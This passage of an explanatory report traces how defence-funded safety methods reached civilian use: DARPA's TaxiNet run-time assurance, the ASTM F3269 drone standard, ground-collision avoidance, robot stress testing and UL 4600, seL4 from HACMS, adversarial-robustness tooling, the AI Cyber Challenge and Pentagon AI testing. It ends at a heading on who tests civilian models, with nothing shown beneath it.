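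Boeing's main requirement was that TaxiNet always keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how the Berkeley team tested this in a flight simulator. The team used VerifAI, a Berkeley program that searches for conditions in which a system breaks its requirements. Boeing didn't at first reveal which pictures it had used for training, so the team had to look for weaknesses without knowing where the gaps in the training data were. In many runs the aircraft, a Cessna, started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had 10 seconds, or about 50 metres of runway at its speed, to get within 1.5 metres and stay there.

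The search found conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway altogether. Retraining the network using these results removed several kinds of failure, though a search can't show that none remain.

Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, instead assumed that the network would fail. The team deliberately put a defect into the learned component and added run-time monitors. Collins reports that the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. A planted defect is a useful test of the switch to the backup and the backup itself, but a defect the engineers hadn't foreseen would be a harder test.

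Boeing then tried the methods on a small test aircraft. When an obstacle appeared during taxiing, the monitors detected it and the aircraft steered around it. When the camera's picture became noisy or obscured, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. DARPA's account doesn't include the number of runs, or how often the monitors missed a problem or stopped the aircraft unnecessarily. The account is therefore good evidence that the parts worked together on a real vehicle, but it doesn't tell us much about how reliable they were. Neema said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

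Other researchers then used TaxiNet to test new methods. *SAVER* (2024), a set of verification tools, analysed a simulated aircraft that started 5 metres from the line, pointing 10 degrees away from the runway's direction, and taxied for 100 metres while random noise disturbed every pixel. It found that the aircraft was less than 90% likely to keep to within 1 metre of the line. That target is stricter than Boeing's 1.5 metres, and missing it doesn't mean that the aircraft left the runway. The result still suggests that disturbing the image can make the controller much less effective.

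Engineers can write equations for how an aircraft rolls and steers, but *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) identifies the camera and network as the main challenge in analysing these systems, because light, weather and lens flaws all affect the picture. Researchers have tried at least two ways around this. The 2021 study of the Cessna replaced the camera with a second network that generates runway pictures for a given position and heading, so that a tool could analyse both networks together. Such a proof covers only the pictures the generator can produce. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) leaves out the camera and network and calculates the conditions their estimates must meet for the rest of the system to stay safe. Somebody still has to check whether real estimates meet those conditions.

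More than one network is called TaxiNet, and a proof about one doesn't apply to the others. The version in *Assumption Generation* has 24 layers, the one in *Quantifying Assurance* has around 100, and the Berkeley team trained its own.

Some of the same researchers later worked on aircraft. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a September 2022 paper by Darren Cofer of Collins and colleagues on a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance.

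### What reached civilian researchers

Civil aviation mattered to the programme because, as Collins pointed out, military aircraft buyers refer to civil certification processes. These call for engineers to specify and verify a component's behaviour completely before it operates. Unless those processes changed, learned components would face obstacles on military aircraft as well.

The clearest evidence of transfer comes from NASA. *AI/ML Assurance*, a set of slides by Brat, Ellis and Brandt about NASA's civil aviation safety research, lists a study of taxiway centreline tracking as a "DARPA use case". NASA used it alongside a study of small rovers to try out methods for proving safety, and also worked with the FAA on a draft standard for machine learning. The label shows that the test problem came from DARPA, but NASA's methods have more varied origins. According to the slides, one of them,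 a program that extracts simple rules from a trained network, comes from a 2019 research paper.

Ideas and tools also moved from NASA to DARPA. Neema's launch briefing illustrated its section on safety cases with a figure from NASA's Ames Research Center. According to *Assured Learning* by Galois, a software company in the programme, Galois planned to write its run-time monitors in Copilot, a programming language it had created with NASA. A civilian engineer who uses Copilot today is therefore not necessarily using a tool that came from defence.

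The programme's link to the neural network verification competition is weaker. Researchers in the competition run their tools on the same networks and compare how many properties each can prove or disprove. The abstract of a DARPA briefing, also called *Assured Autonomy*, lists the competition among the programme's results, along with workshops and a community of researchers. That is good evidence that the programme's participants were involved, but a funder's list of achievements doesn't establish who started the competition or paid for it. A tool can also do well on the competition's benchmark problems without any regulator accepting its proofs.

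DARPA used "dynamic assurance" as the name of one of its research areas in 2017. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites an article on "dynamic assurance cases" for autonomous systems and another on "dynamic safety cases" for the most advanced AI models. The similar wording may reflect DARPA's influence, but other researchers were also working on safety cases that change during operation, and a citation shows only that an author knew of a work.

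### Are the civil rules descended from it?

Civil aviation's documents on machine learning are mostly still drafts or plans. Their status in late 2026 was as follows:

| Document | What it does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASTM F3269 | Describes run-time assurance for drones | Published, with a revised edition in 2021 |
| FAA roadmap | Sets out research and policy plans | Version I, released in 2024 |
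| EASA concept paper | Gives guidance to applicants | Issue 2 published in March 2024, Issue 3 proposed in June 2026 |
| EASA's proposed rules (NPA 2025-07) | Set general requirements for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March 2026, EASA's responses pending |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Sets a development process for learned components | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

The first edition of the ASTM standard appeared in 2017, before DARPA's teams began work in 2018, so it could not have come from their research. Northrop Grumman engineers who recommended the standard also quoted the Defense Science Board's 2016 report on autonomy, which had helped persuade DARPA to start the programme. Two groups working from the same report could easily reach similar conclusions independently.

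The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* includes run-time assurance as a research topic and raises the question about backups discussed above. It refers in general terms to Pentagon research in the area but doesn't mention DARPA. In *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Pham (2024), the FAA's chief adviser on AI, credited the "pioneering effort" of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) with helping to inform the roadmap.

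The FAA has also worked with NASA and industry to explore "overarching properties", a way to approve software by arguing that the developers understood what the users wanted, that the software does it, and that anything else the software does is harmless. The FAA regards the last as the greatest challenge for AI. From September 2021 to September 2024, a separate US project assessed methods for assuring machine learning on aircraft, including run-time assurance. Its report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concluded that aviation still needed new standards and certification processes.

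The defence and civil approaches may have separate origins, since they differ in how they talk about trust. The Defense Science Board put great weight on whether operators could trust autonomous systems. The FAA deliberately avoids talking about trust in AI, because it wants pilots to treat an AI system as equipment for which its designer is responsible.

EASA published its first AI roadmap in February 2020, only days after DARPA announced the programme's first results. Papers by DARPA's researchers could have reached EASA earlier, but the results came too late to explain why Europe started its own work. In an account of its approach for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) points to a European research project on machine learning and to the European Union's AI Act, which its proposed rules are meant to implement in aviation. Assurance cases, a broader term for safety cases, were one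 of the DARPA programme's main ideas, but *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) observed that neither EASA's early machine-learning guidance nor its roadmap explicitly mentioned them.

EASA's proposed rules cover AI that assists people or works with them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal will adapt them to particular parts of aviation. The proposed third issue of the concept paper also covers systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

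ARP6983/ED-324 is a joint project of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, the European partner in the DO-178 avionics software standard. They formed their committee in 2019, during DARPA's first phase. The committee's chairs come from Airbus and Thales, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, and neither company appears in DARPA's account of that phase. But the committee has many other contributors from industry, so people from the DARPA teams may have taken part. Minutes or a citation could show whether they brought the programme's methods.

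The draft is much more cautious than DARPA was. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first edition to networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and don't change afterwards. Developers also can't use it for anything above level C, the level at which the worst result of a failure is "major". Even so, the first ballot received about 1,800 comments, and the planned publication date moved from June to December 2026.

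The FAA similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It expects to approve learned AI by examining every new version before use, and treats learning AI as a lower priority and a subject for further research. Civil regulators have therefore postponed DARPA's most ambitious aim, which was to assure systems that continue to learn.

Run-time assurance may have better prospects, partly because of the draft's level C limit. A network that steers an aircraft along a runway might be too critical for the new standard by itself but acceptable with a trusted monitor and brakes, because DO-178 already lets a monitor lower the level of the software it checks. Designers who want to use learned components would have a commercial reason to adopt run-time assurance, whether they heard of it from DARPA, NASA or ASTM.

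## Which other defence-funded safety methods are in civilian use?

At least three such methods have civilian users. A system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground helped to shape ASTM F3269, the drone standard discussed in the previous section. Engineers who had tested military robots led the writing of a safety standard for self-driving cars. Commercial products now include seL4, an operating-system kernel that DARPA helped to test on a helicopter. DARPA has also paid for software that attacks machine-learning models and for software that repairs code. Much of this software is free to download, but that doesn't show that anyone uses it.

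### From fighter jets to a drone standard

Most F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. High g-forces can make pilots pass out, and a pilot absorbed in a target can forget how close the ground is. The Air Force and NASA began researching an automatic remedy in the mid-1980s. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the Air Force Research Laboratory with developing the resulting automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014.

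The system has to wait as long as it safely can, because pilots attacking a ground target dive on purpose and would soon switch off software that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command describes design rules under which the system should activate only when it has to, then fly the aircraft out of danger by itself. The system keeps predicting the path the jet would take if an automatic pull-up began now, and compares that path with a terrain map. It takes over when the path is about to enter a safety margin above the ground.

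In an invented example, a jet dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height every second. Rolling the wings level and starting the pull-up takes one second. The pull-up then accelerates the jet at 40 metres per second squared, at right angles to its path, so the jet follows a circle with a radius of 250² ÷ 40, or about 1,560 metres. It loses another 1,560 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres, while levelling out. With a margin of 50 metres, the system must take over at 125 + 210 + 50, or about 385 metres above the ground.

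In a 60-degree dive, the same calculation gives about 1,050 metres. A fixed threshold at that height would interrupt many harmless low flights, while one at 385 metres would be far too late for the steeper dive. The height also varies in real incidents. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over a Nevada range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots woke during the pull-up.

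Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. Cases like the two in Nevada are strong evidence that the system saved the pilot, because an unconscious pilot can't pull up. If a pilot was only distracted, investigators have to judge whether the pilot would have noticed in time. The laboratory also estimates that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying into the ground and that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. These estimates imply that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths, but they don't measure an actual fall in deaths.

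The civil standard grew partly out of this work. Hook, a professor at the University of Tulsa, and Skoog, who led autonomy research at NASA's Armstrong centre, describe the steps in their slides, *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*. Between 2012 and 2017, the researchers restructured the fighter software to suit any type of vehicle and began working with the FAA on versions for private aircraft and small drones. They then added monitors for other dangers, such as leaving permitted airspace. A component they called the "moral compass" decided which danger to deal with first, ranking human life above the aircraft and the aircraft above the mission. Hook and Skoog report that the FAA concluded the researchers had "found the golden ring for certifying autonomy". ASTM set up a working group to turn the design into a standard, which it published in October 2017.

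*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's second edition, traces the standard to a wider range of earlier work. It begins with the Simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple, reliable controller protects a more capable one. It also credits two studies for the Air Force Research Laboratory, from 2013 and 2015, and links NASA's later work on multiple monitors mainly to the second edition. The two histories differ on how much the first edition drew on the fighter system, but both include defence research. Some of Simplex's developers also worked at the Software Engineering Institute, the Pentagon-funded centre that developed the Capability Maturity Model.

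The text of the standard supports the link. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor switches control from a component that is not fully trusted to a trusted backup. Its first appendix explains the method using ground-collision avoidance and cites the F-16. The component that is not fully trusted is the pilot in that example and a machine-learning autopilot in the second appendix.

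A general standard also needed a rule for where the method works. Under F3269, designers first work out all the conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble, and then all those in which some backup can keep the aircraft safe. The aircraft may rely on run-time assurance only where the two sets overlap:

covered conditions = conditions a monitor can handle ∩ conditions a backup can handle

Suppose a delivery drone's monitor works over farmland by day and night, but its backup is an emergency landing in an empty field, which the drone can find only in daylight. The drone is therefore allowed to fly over farmland only by day. Designers can extend these hours by improving the backup, but not by improving the monitor.

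Civilian researchers at the German Aerospace Center applied the idea in a study of a cargo drone. A monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it can't fly over a town. The study shows use in research, which is weaker evidence than a regulator's approval of a commercial drone on this basis would be.

ASTM's F3269 is voluntary. Its first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), offers guidance to applicants who must give an aviation authority evidence of safety. According to the 2021 edition, there was still no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such components. The technique and vocabulary have moved into civil aviation, but an applicant still has to persuade the regulator that they are enough.

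### From robot testing to self-driving cars

The Pentagon's acceptance tests for unmanned vehicles used to focus on physical qualities such as mobility, endurance and the temperatures a vehicle could stand. According to *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center paid for a tool that would test the software as rigorously. NREC built the tool, Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA), under an Army contract.

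The tool feeds a robot bad data and checks for dangerous behaviour. It descends from Ballista, an earlier Carnegie Mellon project that sent invalid values to ordinary operating systems. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues) reports that Ballista tested 30 systems, including several versions of Windows, and found 57 functions that could each crash the whole machine with a single bad call.

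Robots need a different kind of test because they respond continuously to their surroundings. If a tester sends one made-up command to a robot that is standing still, the robot may simply ignore it. ASTAA instead changes data while the robot is running:

1. Testers write down safety rules, such as "the vehicle never exceeds its speed limit".
2. The tool intercepts messages between parts of the robot and leaves most of them alone, so the robot keeps working.
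3. In a few messages it replaces one value with another from a list of troublesome ones, such as an enormous number or an empty field.
4. A monitor checks whether the robot crashes, freezes or breaks a safety rule.
5. Where possible, the tool repeats the failure with fewer and fewer changes until it finds the smallest set that causes it.

One of the values on the list is "not a number", which computers use for the result of a meaningless calculation such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is greater than another number comes out false. One robot tested whether its current speed was greater than its limit. When the speed reading became "not a number", the test was always false, and the robot sped up indefinitely. Another vehicle broke its limit only in reverse, because its software treated reverse speeds as negative and therefore below the limit.

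Over five years the team tested 17 systems from commercial, defence and academic projects, and analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 of them. About 69% of the bugs caused a crash or a freeze. But in one system that had written safety rules, 64% of the bugs broke those rules without causing either, so a tester watching only for crashes and freezes would have missed them. A bad value in just one field was enough to trigger 42% of all the bugs. Simple checks on incoming data would have prevented most of them.

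Confidentiality agreements stopped the team from publishing results for individual systems, and its data didn't allow a comparison with ordinary testing. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) write that the tool commonly found defects that extensive field testing had missed. That is plausible, since a driver can't easily make a sensor send invalid data at the right moment, but both had helped to develop the method. ASTAA also tests the software around a neural network more than the network's accuracy. On the medical drone, it might reveal that an impossible altitude reading makes the drone dive, but not that the network fails to recognise an icy wire.

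People from these projects took their experience into the car industry. Michael Wagner co-founded Edge Case Research and ran it while managing ASTAA, according to a Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute seminar notice. WESA, a Pittsburgh radio station, traces the company to defence projects at the university in the 1990s. Philip Koopman, who worked on both Ballista and ASTAA, became its chief technology officer. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) then worked with Koopman to develop UL 4600, its safety standard for autonomous vehicles.

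The drafting of UL 4600 also shows the defence connection. In their paper on the planned standard, Koopman, Ferrell and colleagues (2019), including Wagner, thank a drafting team from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case and cite MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard. In Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman explains that the drafters designed UL 4600 to work with MIL-STD-882 and the car industry's ISO 26262, but it requires neither.

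UL 4600 is still not a civilian version of ASTAA. It requires developers to present a safety case and sets out what the case should cover, but lets them choose the technology and design process. Safety cases also have a substantial civilian history. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. The documented transfer is of people who had learned from defence work how autonomous machines fail. It is harder to say how much of the standard's text came from that work and how much from the car makers, insurers, regulators and others on the voting panel.

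Companies may treat UL 4600 as guidance instead of seeking certification, according to ULSE, the standards organisation that now publishes it. ULSE reports that the self-driving companies Waymo and Aurora both refer to the standard in their safety documents. An independent assessor has to check that the safety case is complete and traceable, but the assessor can be an employee of the developer. The standard "is not a test", according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, and it sets no acceptable level of risk. A developer can therefore follow it without an outsider deciding whether the vehicle is safe enough.

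On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised rules that require companies to have a safety case to get a permit for testing or deploying autonomous vehicles. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV can bring in outside experts to evaluate it. The DMV can also refuse or revoke a permit. Before entering commercial driverless service, a light vehicle must complete at least 100,000 test miles and a heavy vehicle at least a million.

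A company submits a detailed description of its safety case and explains how its evidence supports it, but doesn't have to hand over all the evidence. The evaluation will therefore depend heavily on which evidence officials ask to see. The California DMV changed the submission requirement to this after companies commented on an earlier draft, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) credits the 14 areas in the state's requirement to best practices from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, not to UL 4600. The DMV rejected some commenters' complaint that the state was asking for more than UL 4600's definition of a safety case. Defence experience reached UL 4600, a voluntary standard, through Edge Case, but California's power to keep a vehicle off the road comes from state law.

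### Software that attackers couldn't break

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) set out to build vehicle software that hackers couldn't take over. One of its teams had US$18 million and four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. The team brought together the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the Australian research organisation NICTA. From the start, DARPA wanted the technology to reach both defence and commercial users, Aviation Today (2016) reported.

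NICTA contributed seL4, a microkernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory, and a microkernel is one kept as small as possible. In 2009, NICTA's researchers finished a mathematical proof that seL4's code meets its specification. This went further than the Orange Book's top grade, which required formal verification only of the design.

The proof covered 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. That is about two lines per person per working day, no faster than specialists worked in the Orange Book era. The kernel's small size made the proof feasible. The proof predates HACMS by about three years, so this transfer began with civilian research moving into a defence programme.

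Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, started the HACMS programme while at DARPA. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their methods on a quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA (2025).

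The main defence was separation. On the quadcopter, one computer handled basic flight and a second handled the mission. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* describes how the seL4 kernel divided up the second computer. Less important software, such as the camera software, ran inside a sealed-off copy of Linux, while the programs that communicated with the ground ran outside it. If attackers took over Linux, seL4 would still block them from the other programs' memory.

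A professional red team attacked the quadcopter before and after the changes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The first time, the attackers broke in through the video camera, overwrote the encryption keys that protected the pilot's commands, and flew the drone to their own base. After the changes, they could still interrupt the camera over its unprotected Wi-Fi, but they couldn't reach the flight controls or the encryption. The magazine also reports that hackers at the DEF CON security convention failed to break in.

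The helicopter's weak point was a USB port that crews used to store flight data. The red team wrote a virus that it could insert there, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). This attack looked promising because the helicopter's camera could guide its flight, for example by locking on to a point on the ground for it to circle. DARPA reports that the red team later attacked the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board, and failed. The pilots couldn't tell the protected software from the original.

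These trials are better evidence than most demonstrations because the attackers had beaten the original quadcopter and then tried again. But a failed attack shows only that those people didn't find a way in with the time and access they had. The proof gives stronger assurance about the kernel, but it doesn't cover every program on the aircraft or sensors that give wrong readings. If the medical drone ran on seL4, a hacked camera program couldn't rewrite the flight software, but the neural network could still miss a wire and the kernel would pass on the error.

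Linux Magazine's *Drone Brain Goes Open Source* reported the 2014 release of the seL4 kernel's code, which anyone can now use. DARPA states that tools from the programme have reached commercial industry, but doesn't name any companies in its summary. NIO, a Chinese electric-car maker, has built part of its vehicle operating system on seL4. This is civilian use of a kernel that DARPA helped to develop and test, but it doesn't show that NIO uses the other HACMS tools or chose seL4 because of the helicopter trials.

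Developers decide for themselves whether to use this kind of software. Under DO-178C, they may replace some tests with mathematical proofs, but they don't have to. A manufacturer that already has a certified operating system would have to pay to replace it, and most passengers would never notice the added protection.

### A toolbox for attacking neural networks

In 2019 DARPA announced GARD, a programme to defend machine-learning models against deliberate deception. The software it supported included the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attacks and defences that developers can run on their own models. IBM had released the toolbox as a company project in 2018, and defence money later helped to extend it.

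A simplified network shows how one of the attacks works. Suppose a wire detector multiplies each pixel of a picture by a weight, adds up the results and reports a wire if the total is above zero. A certain picture has 10,000 pixels and scores 0.8, so the detector correctly reports a wire. The attacker changes every pixel by just 0.01, up or down, always in the direction that lowers the score. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, the score falls by

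10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The new score is −0.2, and the detector no longer reports the wire. No single pixel has changed enough for a person to notice, but the 10,000 tiny changes all push the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would do much less harm, because most of its changes would cancel out. In a real network, the software has to calculate how each pixel affects the result, but the principle is similar.

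Developers can use such attacks to find weaknesses in their models, but a defence that stops the attacks in the toolbox can still fail against one designed specifically to beat it. GARD's teams therefore also built Armory, a test platform for comparing defences under the same attacks.

IBM moved the toolbox to a civilian open-source foundation in 2020, and academic researchers use it in published experiments. Its civilian use is well documented, but this is only partly a transfer from defence because the toolbox began as a civilian project. A company can run every attack in the toolbox and still release a model that fails them all, unless a customer or regulator has asked for the results.

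The Pentagon's AI office publishes further testing tools under a programme called JATIC. They are designed to check models that the armed forces might buy, and their availability alone doesn't show that civilian companies have adopted them.

### A contest to find and repair flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge focused on civilian software from the start. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, and offered millions of dollars in prizes for AI systems that could find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers chose widely used open-source programs because hospitals, utilities and many other organisations depend on them.

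For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in copies of these programs. A competing system could prove it had found a flaw by producing an input that triggered it, such as a malformed file that made the program crash. The system then wrote a repair, and the organisers checked that the input no longer triggered the flaw and that the program still passed its normal tests. A repair could pass these checks and still break something the tests don't cover.

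The seven finalists' systems together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote repairs for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task. The real flaws are the more interesting result because they were in software people were already using, and because planted flaws may be easier to find than the mistakes programmers naturally make.

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems, and released four of the seven when it announced the results. It also set aside $1.4 million to help teams fit the technology into software that critical infrastructure depends on. The organisers evidently didn't expect maintainers to adopt the systems just because the code was free. An overworked volunteer maintainer has to install the system, pay for computing and review each suggested repair before getting any benefit. The best evidence of adoption in 2026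 would be regular use in projects' daily work, which neither the release nor the contest scores demonstrate.

### Why some routes work better than others

Publishing code is the easiest way to transfer a safety technique to civilian users, and the hardest to trace. A car maker can download seL4 without asking DARPA, and a student can run IBM's toolbox without knowing that the Pentagon paid for part of it. The technique transfers unchanged because the code performs it, but new users are not obliged to act on the results.

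People carry knowledge between projects that is harder to put into code, such as which failures to expect and which excuses to distrust. Koopman and Wagner carried such knowledge between their work on military robots and on cars. Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, took part in both HACMS and the later Assured Autonomy programme, as did Galois and the University of Minnesota. Such links are easy to document, but they rarely show which earlier job an idea in a finished standard came from.

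A start-up gives these people a reason to keep selling the method after the grant ends, if customers will pay for it. Edge Case still serves both commercial and defence customers. It had six customer agreements across the two markets when it launched Guardian, its risk-tracking software, according to Help Net Security's *Edge Case launches Guardian, an AI platform for tracking risk*.

Standards committees are slower, but they produce a text that regulators can cite. They also have to make a method general enough for everyone, which is how a system for fighter jets in a dive became a rule about monitors and backups on any drone. However, a general text leaves more decisions to the developer, and UL 4600 even lets the developer choose the assessor.

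Well-known cases like these can't show how often defence research is put to civilian use. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined DARPA's wider record. GAO couldn't reliably report how many of the 150 programmes DARPA completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014 had passed their technology on to any user, military or commercial, because DARPA had defined and assessed the outcomes too inconsistently.

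GAO examined ten programmes closely and identified four things that helped: demand for the technology, lasting DARPA interest in the research area, close work with the future user, and clear technical goals. Demand is probably the hardest of these to create for a safety method. The Air Force wanted ground-collision avoidance because it was losing pilots and aircraft. A company that has never had a serious accident may see little reason to buy a stress test. But to run driverless cars in California, it now needs a safety case, and it may need the test results to support that case.

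## Does civilian AI have anything like independent military testing?

Civilian AI has only a partial equivalent of independent military testing. Government bodies in the United States and Britain test civilian AI models, sometimes before release, but companies take part voluntarily and the testers can't block a model's release. The European Commission can order a model off the market, though a company doesn't need its approval to launch one. The Pentagon's independent test office has firmer powers, but only over large military programmes, and it lost about half of its civilian posts between May 2025 and January 2026.

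### What the test office can stop

The company that makes a missile and the officers who run the programme both want the missile to pass its tests. In 1983 Congress created an office outside both groups, led by a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation who reports to the defence secretary and to Congress.

The office oversees tests but doesn't run them. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), contractors and the government both carry out developmental tests, but only the government carries out operational ones. The Army, Navy and Air Force each have organisations that run these tests. The director approves the plans for major programmes, monitors the testing and judges the results.

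By law, a major programme can't begin operational testing until the director has approved the test plan, and it can't begin full production until the testing is finished and the director has reported on it. The report must state whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.

The director can't cancel a weapon, though. Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, described the director as the secretary's senior adviser on operational testing. If the director reports that a radar fails in heavy rain, the secretary may still buy it. But the congressional committees that approve the money receive the same report, so the secretary may have to defend the purchase to them.

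### Data becomes part of the test

The medical drone's network learned to recognise wires from pictures, so testers have to examine the pictures as well as the drone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI, distinguishes four sets of data:

1. Training data, from which the network learns.
2. Validation data, which the developer uses to adjust the network's settings.
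3. Test data, which developers and testers share so that both measure the finished network in the same way.
4. Independent test data, which the testers keep from the developer and which include nothing from the other three sets.

The fourth set is necessary because a developer can do well on shared data by luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the drone's network, each of which truly recognises 95% of power lines, and tests them all on the same 1,000 pictures. Chance typically moves a score up or down by about 0.7 percentage points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will score about 96.3%. The developer could submit that version and appear to meet a 96% requirement, but it would score about 95% on pictures the developer has never seen.

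The independent data should also include situations unlike the training data. The manual suggests measuring whether a dataset contains the combinations of conditions that occur in real operation. Suppose five things affect the drone's camera: light, weather, season, background and type of wire. If each has four settings, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. There are only 160 pairs of settings, such as low sun with freezing rain, and each picture covers ten of them, so a well-chosen set of 16 pictures can include every pair. Testers would need many more pictures to measure an error rate, and they could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, or one that depends on a condition nobody listed.

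Testers also have to find out whether the people using the system can predict what it will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time. At the clinic, a medic might have a button that stops the drone. Counting the network's mistakes wouldn't reveal that the medic had stopped watching after fifty uneventful landings.

Updates create the most work. To show with 95% confidence that the network spots at least 99% of wires, testers need about 300 passes without a miss. If the maker changed the network every week, repeating the test after each change would take about 15,600 passes a year. The manual therefore calls for automated testing wherever possible, and for programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger a new operational test. Fitting an unchanged network onto a smaller computer can also affect its performance, which testers have to consider too.

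These procedures suit the drone better than a chatbot. The manual focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples, and it excludes generative AI until test methods for it mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests, but such guidance is generally optional. A civilian tester could adopt the use of withheld data and the triggers for retesting, but would still have to decide what counts as a pass for a system that writes text or carries out open-ended tasks.

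### Defence testers also borrow from companies

Military testers traditionally check a weapon against requirements that officials set while engineers are designing it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, found that this works badly for AI. Testers need one set of requirements for the model alone and another for the model inside an aircraft or a command system, and a software update can change the results for both. Narrow requirements could also lead the Air Force to reject a system that performed better than expected overall but missed one specified figure.

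The committee recommended the approach of Project Maven, which used commercial software to analyse video from drones. Maven's staff searched for existing requirements that the software could meet instead of writing new ones, then improved the software using feedback from its users. The committee also wanted a senior official to lead AI testing across the Air Force and combine traditional engineering principles with the best methods from universities, companies and other government testers.

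GAO gave similar advice in its 2025 report, which compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies. Those companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles and keep asking users for feedback. The policies that cover most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The military is trying to adopt them from industry, so an AI company that tests each new version of a model on its users' tasks is probably not copying the military.

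### Where the term TEVV came from

The term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) probably came from defence. A Pentagon working group on autonomous systems used it in the title of a research strategy in 2015. According to the National Academies, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, urged the armed services in 2021 to "establish a TEVV framework and culture". NIST, the civilian standards agency, then used the term throughout its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

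The dates are consistent with a transfer, and the abbreviation is awkward enough that two groups are unlikely to have invented it separately. The commission is a plausible link because its advice covered both military and civilian agencies. But the dates and the shared term don't prove who brought it to NIST, and civilian software engineers had been verifying and validating programs for decades before the term appeared.

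NIST has kept using the term TEVV. In March 2026 it listed TEVV among the subjects on which it was drafting standards for outside bodies to develop further (NIST, 2026). In August it released a draft method called the TEVV-Athlon, in which an organisation decides what it wants to know about an AI system, then builds its own assessment from a series of tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). That is useful for a hospital choosing software. The draft shares the military's vocabulary and some of its technique, but it lacks the military's independent check, in which an official outside the programme approves the test plan.

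### Who tests civilian models?

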